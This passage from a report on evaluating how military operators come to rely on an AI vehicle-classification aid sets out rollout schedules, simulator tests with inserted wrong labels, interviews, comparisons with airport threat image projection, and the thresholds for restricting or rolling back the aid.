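| 6–10 | no aid | 0–3 months | 3–6 months | 6–9 months |
| 11–15 | no aid | no aid | 0–3 months | 3–6 months |

The staggered start lets evaluators separate the effects of experience from those of other changes. Suppose operators in the first group check 90% of labels in their first month and 60% in their seventh, when a new campaign has doubled their workload. If the third group starts that same month and checks 75%, about half of the first group's 30-point fall comes from the campaign and half from experience.

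The army should draw lots for the order in which units start, because if the most enthusiastic units went first, evaluators could mistake enthusiasm for an effect of experience. Each group should also have its own instructors. If operators from the first group trained the third, the newcomers might learn not to check the aid before they had any experience of their own, as may have happened among Patriot crews.

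Units without the aid can provide a baseline. The aid can run on their video with its labels hidden while operators classify vehicles by hand. Analysts would then review the cases where the operator and the aid disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, since both could be wrong. This would give the aid's error rate and the operators' unaided accuracy, including on the vehicles that the aid gets wrong. If unaided operators classify 80% of those vehicles correctly, but only 35% when the wrong label is on the screen, the label is misleading the operators who see it. The army might accept that loss if the aid helped enough with the 499 vehicles in 500 that it labels correctly.

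### What each operator does

Each operator spends an hour in a simulator before she receives the aid, and again after she has seen 200, 750, 2,250 and 4,500 labels. At the usual pace, the later sessions come after four shifts, one month, three months and six months. Evaluators schedule them by label count because some operators use the aid much more than others. In each session she classifies 100 recorded clips, without the aid the first time and with its labels after that.

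In each unit, four operators chosen by lot see five wrong labels in every session from the second onwards. The other four see only correct labels until the session at 4,500. Evaluators can then make two comparisons:

- The first four operators' response to the first wrong label after 200 labels, set against the other four's response after 4,500, shows the effect of long use.
- At 4,500 labels, the difference between the two halves of the unit shows whether the earlier tests changed behaviour.

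Across 15 units, each half has 60 operators. Each group needs 42 to show a fall in detection from 70% to 40%, according to the earlier calculation. If one operator in five moves to another post within six months, 48 remain in the later group, which is still enough.

Evaluators should tell operators from the start that some sessions contain wrong labels. If they kept this secret, operators who saw the errors would soon tell the others, and all of them would have reason to distrust the evaluators. After each session, evaluators should explain that they inserted the errors and give the aid's real error rate, because five errors in 100 labels is 25 times the normal rate.

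Operators who expect a test will check more carefully than usual, but evaluators can roughly correct for this using logs from ordinary shifts. Suppose an operator checks 90% of the labels in the simulator and catches 72% of the errors. She recognises 80% of the errors she checks (0.72/0.90). If she checks only 45% of labels on ordinary shifts, she probably catches at most about 36% of the errors (0.80 × 0.45). The figure may be lower, since her checks are probably quicker when nobody is testing her.

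In this design, evaluators cannot control when an operator encounters her first real error. By the time she has seen 4,500 labels, the aid will have made about nine mistakes on her screen. The first comparison is therefore between short and long experience with the aid, and evaluators have to ask her whether she noticed any earlier errors.

Each week she also answers a three-item trust questionnaire twice, once about vehicles in the open and once about vehicles partly hidden by trees. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring trust separately by task and condition because operators often answer a general question about trust with "it depends".

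Over six months, each operator spends about 13 minutes on questionnaires and five hours in the simulator, which is less than 1% of her working time if shifts last eight hours. For 120 operators, the army needs 600 simulator hours and analysts to review the video. Some of those hours could come from simulator time it already sets aside for training.

### Interviews after failures

A log can record that an operator accepted a wrong label without enlarging the image, but not why. An interviewer should speak to her within a day and, before telling her that the label was wrong, ask what she saw and what she expected. She may have been answering the radio, or a colleague may have told her that the aid never misses a truck. If an operator enlarged the image and still accepted the label, the interviewer can find out whether she failed to notice the evidence or explained it away.

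If interviews followed only failures, operators would know that an invitation meant they had made a mistake. Evaluators should therefore also arrange interviews about some correct decisions, and not tell the interviewer whether a decision was correct. The added interviews also provide a comparison. If half of the operators who accepted a wrong label were busy with the radio, but so were half of those who accepted a correct one, the radio explains little about the mistakes.

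Operators may still fear that their commanders will use the results against them, and might therefore check everything during the evaluation or say little in interviews. To reassure them, an outside evaluator could keep the list that links names to code numbers and give commanders results only for whole units. But the evaluator might then be unable to warn a commander about an operator who accepts almost everything. The army should decide in advance how to handle such cases, for example by letting the evaluator send any operator for further training without giving the reason.

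### Inserted threats at airports

Airports already test screeners during live work. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. If the software added it, she gets a message and looks at the X-ray again without the added image. If the software didn't add it, staff search the bag. The software also records the added threats she misses.

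Over time, the records show how often each screener finds threats, which kinds she misses and whether she misses more late in a shift. One month's results are imprecise, however. If she sees 30 inserted threats in a month and finds 80% of them, chance could move that figure by about 14 percentage points either way, so a supervisor would need several months of records to recognise a modest decline. False alarms are harder to measure than misses, since a bag she stops may contain something that does look like a weapon.

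The inserted images probably also raise the share of threats that she reports, because they make threats less rare. This helps an airport that always uses the software, but the results don't show how well she would do without it.

Threat image projection measures how well operators detect inserted targets. To measure how much operators rely on an aid, evaluators would also have to make the aid mislabel an inserted target or leave it unmarked.

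### Why live insertion is dangerous with weapons

An airport screener can hold a bag while finding out whether a threat was real, but a weapons crew may have only seconds to decide. If evaluators inserted a false military vehicle into live video, the crew might fire at a real place, or report the vehicle to another unit that then fired. If evaluators labelled a real military vehicle as civilian, they might hide a threat. A crew used to inserted targets could also mistake a real target for a test and hesitate.

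Tests could also reduce the reporting of real faults. If evaluators had planted nine of every ten wrong labels, an operator who noticed one would assume it was a test and might not report it. The airport software avoids this problem by immediately telling the screener when an item was a test.

Porter and colleagues suggest that the connections that record a system's data could also feed it invented inputs for training. They acknowledge that this could give an adversary a way to attack, and say that the military must weigh the risk for each system. An enemy who controlled such a connection could add nonexistent vehicles to a crew's screen or remove real ones.

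Inserting errors into live video is defensible only if the video cannot lead to a shot or a warning to others. Even then, a false vehicle can distract the operator from a real one. If an aid is connected to weapons, evaluators should insert errors in simulators and exercises instead.

### Simulators and exercises

In a simulator, evaluators know the right answer and can show every operator the same wrong label at the same point. They can also repeat the test after an update without endangering anyone. Operators bring their habits from using the real aid, so a one-hour session can reveal habits that took half a year to form. But they may behave differently when they know no lives are at risk and have no radio to answer. Playing recorded radio calls and giving operators a log to fill in would restore some of the work that normally competes for their attention.

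An exercise is closer to real operations, with real equipment, tired crews and commanders who want answers. Evaluators can use satellite trackers on the vehicles to check which labels were right. But exercises are expensive and produce few cases, and each crew sees vehicles from different distances and in different light. If one unit catches a wrong label and another misses it, the second may have had a worse view.

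Armies also rarely have enough enemy equipment to exercise against. If a friendly vehicle plays an enemy tank, an aid may correctly identify it as friendly, which spoils the exercise. Porter and colleagues propose changing the label inside the system so that it treats, for instance, a shipping container as a tank. They note that this works only if the system produces readable results at intermediate stages. For an aid that only advises, evaluators could change the label just before it reaches the operator's screen. They should never do this in an exercise with live ammunition, and a safety officer who can see the true labels should be able to stop the exercise at any time.

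Mezzacappa and colleagues have already gathered trust data from more than 80 soldiers in table-top, simulated and force-on-force events and in engineering trials. Measuring the same soldiers in both a simulator and an exercise would show whether their behavior in the simulator predicts their behavior in the field. In the design for 15 units, each unit could take part in one exercise after about six months, and testers could insert one or two wrong labels at busy moments.

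### Results that should lead to action

Evaluators and commanders should agree on how to respond to the results before the first ones arrive. Otherwise, people who have invested in the aid may explain away a bad result. The thresholds below are examples, and an army would set its own according to the harm an error could do.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Operators check fewer than half of the labels for partly hidden vehicles, but recognise most errors when they do check | Retrain them with wrong labels for such vehicles |
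| Operators reject more than a fifth of correct labels, or often switch the aid off | Repair any fault they have found, then retrain them with examples of the aid's successes |
| A unit catches fewer than 28 of 40 inserted errors in two sessions in a row | Forbid attacks based on the aid's label unless a second person, who has not seen the label, agrees |
| Crews let more errors through after an update, and training does not correct this | Return to the previous version |

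The figure of 40 comes from eight operators with five wrong labels each, so it applies from the session at 4,500 labels, when the whole unit sees errors. The rule requires two sessions because one bad result can happen by chance. A unit that really catches 80% of errors has about a 4% chance of catching fewer than 28 of the 40. With 15 such units, there is a 48% chance that at least one will catch fewer than 28 in any given round of sessions, but only about a 3% chance that one will do so twice in a row. A unit that really catches only 60% will do so twice in a row about 76% of the time. These figures assume that each result is independent, though one careless operator can account for several misses.

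The second session should follow within days, and the unit should work under the restriction until then. A unit that fails twice could go back to full use after passing two sessions. Retraining alone would be a weak response to failure, since training has not reliably prevented people from following wrong advice.

### After each update

When a new version arrives, evaluators first count its new errors on recorded clips. If there are almost none, they can just monitor the logs. Otherwise, some randomly chosen units should receive the update a month before the rest, unless it fixes an urgent fault. Their operators do one simulator session just before the update, another just after it and a third 200 labels later. The sessions should include clips where the new version makes new errors and clips where it corrects old ones.

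Suppose the old version gets 20 of 10,000 clips wrong, and crews catch 70% of these errors, so six get through. The new version gets 12 wrong, but eight of those are new errors on vehicles that crews have learned not to check. If crews catch 70% of the four old errors and 25% of the eight new ones, about seven get through, one more than before.

The army should then show crews examples of the new errors before it considers a rollback. If they learn to catch 60% of them, only about four errors get through in total, and the new version is worth keeping. If they still catch 25% after another 200 labels, the army should go back to the old version while developers work on the new errors. The army should repeat the simulator session after a rollback too, because a rollback is another change that operators have to learn and it brings back the errors that the update had corrected.
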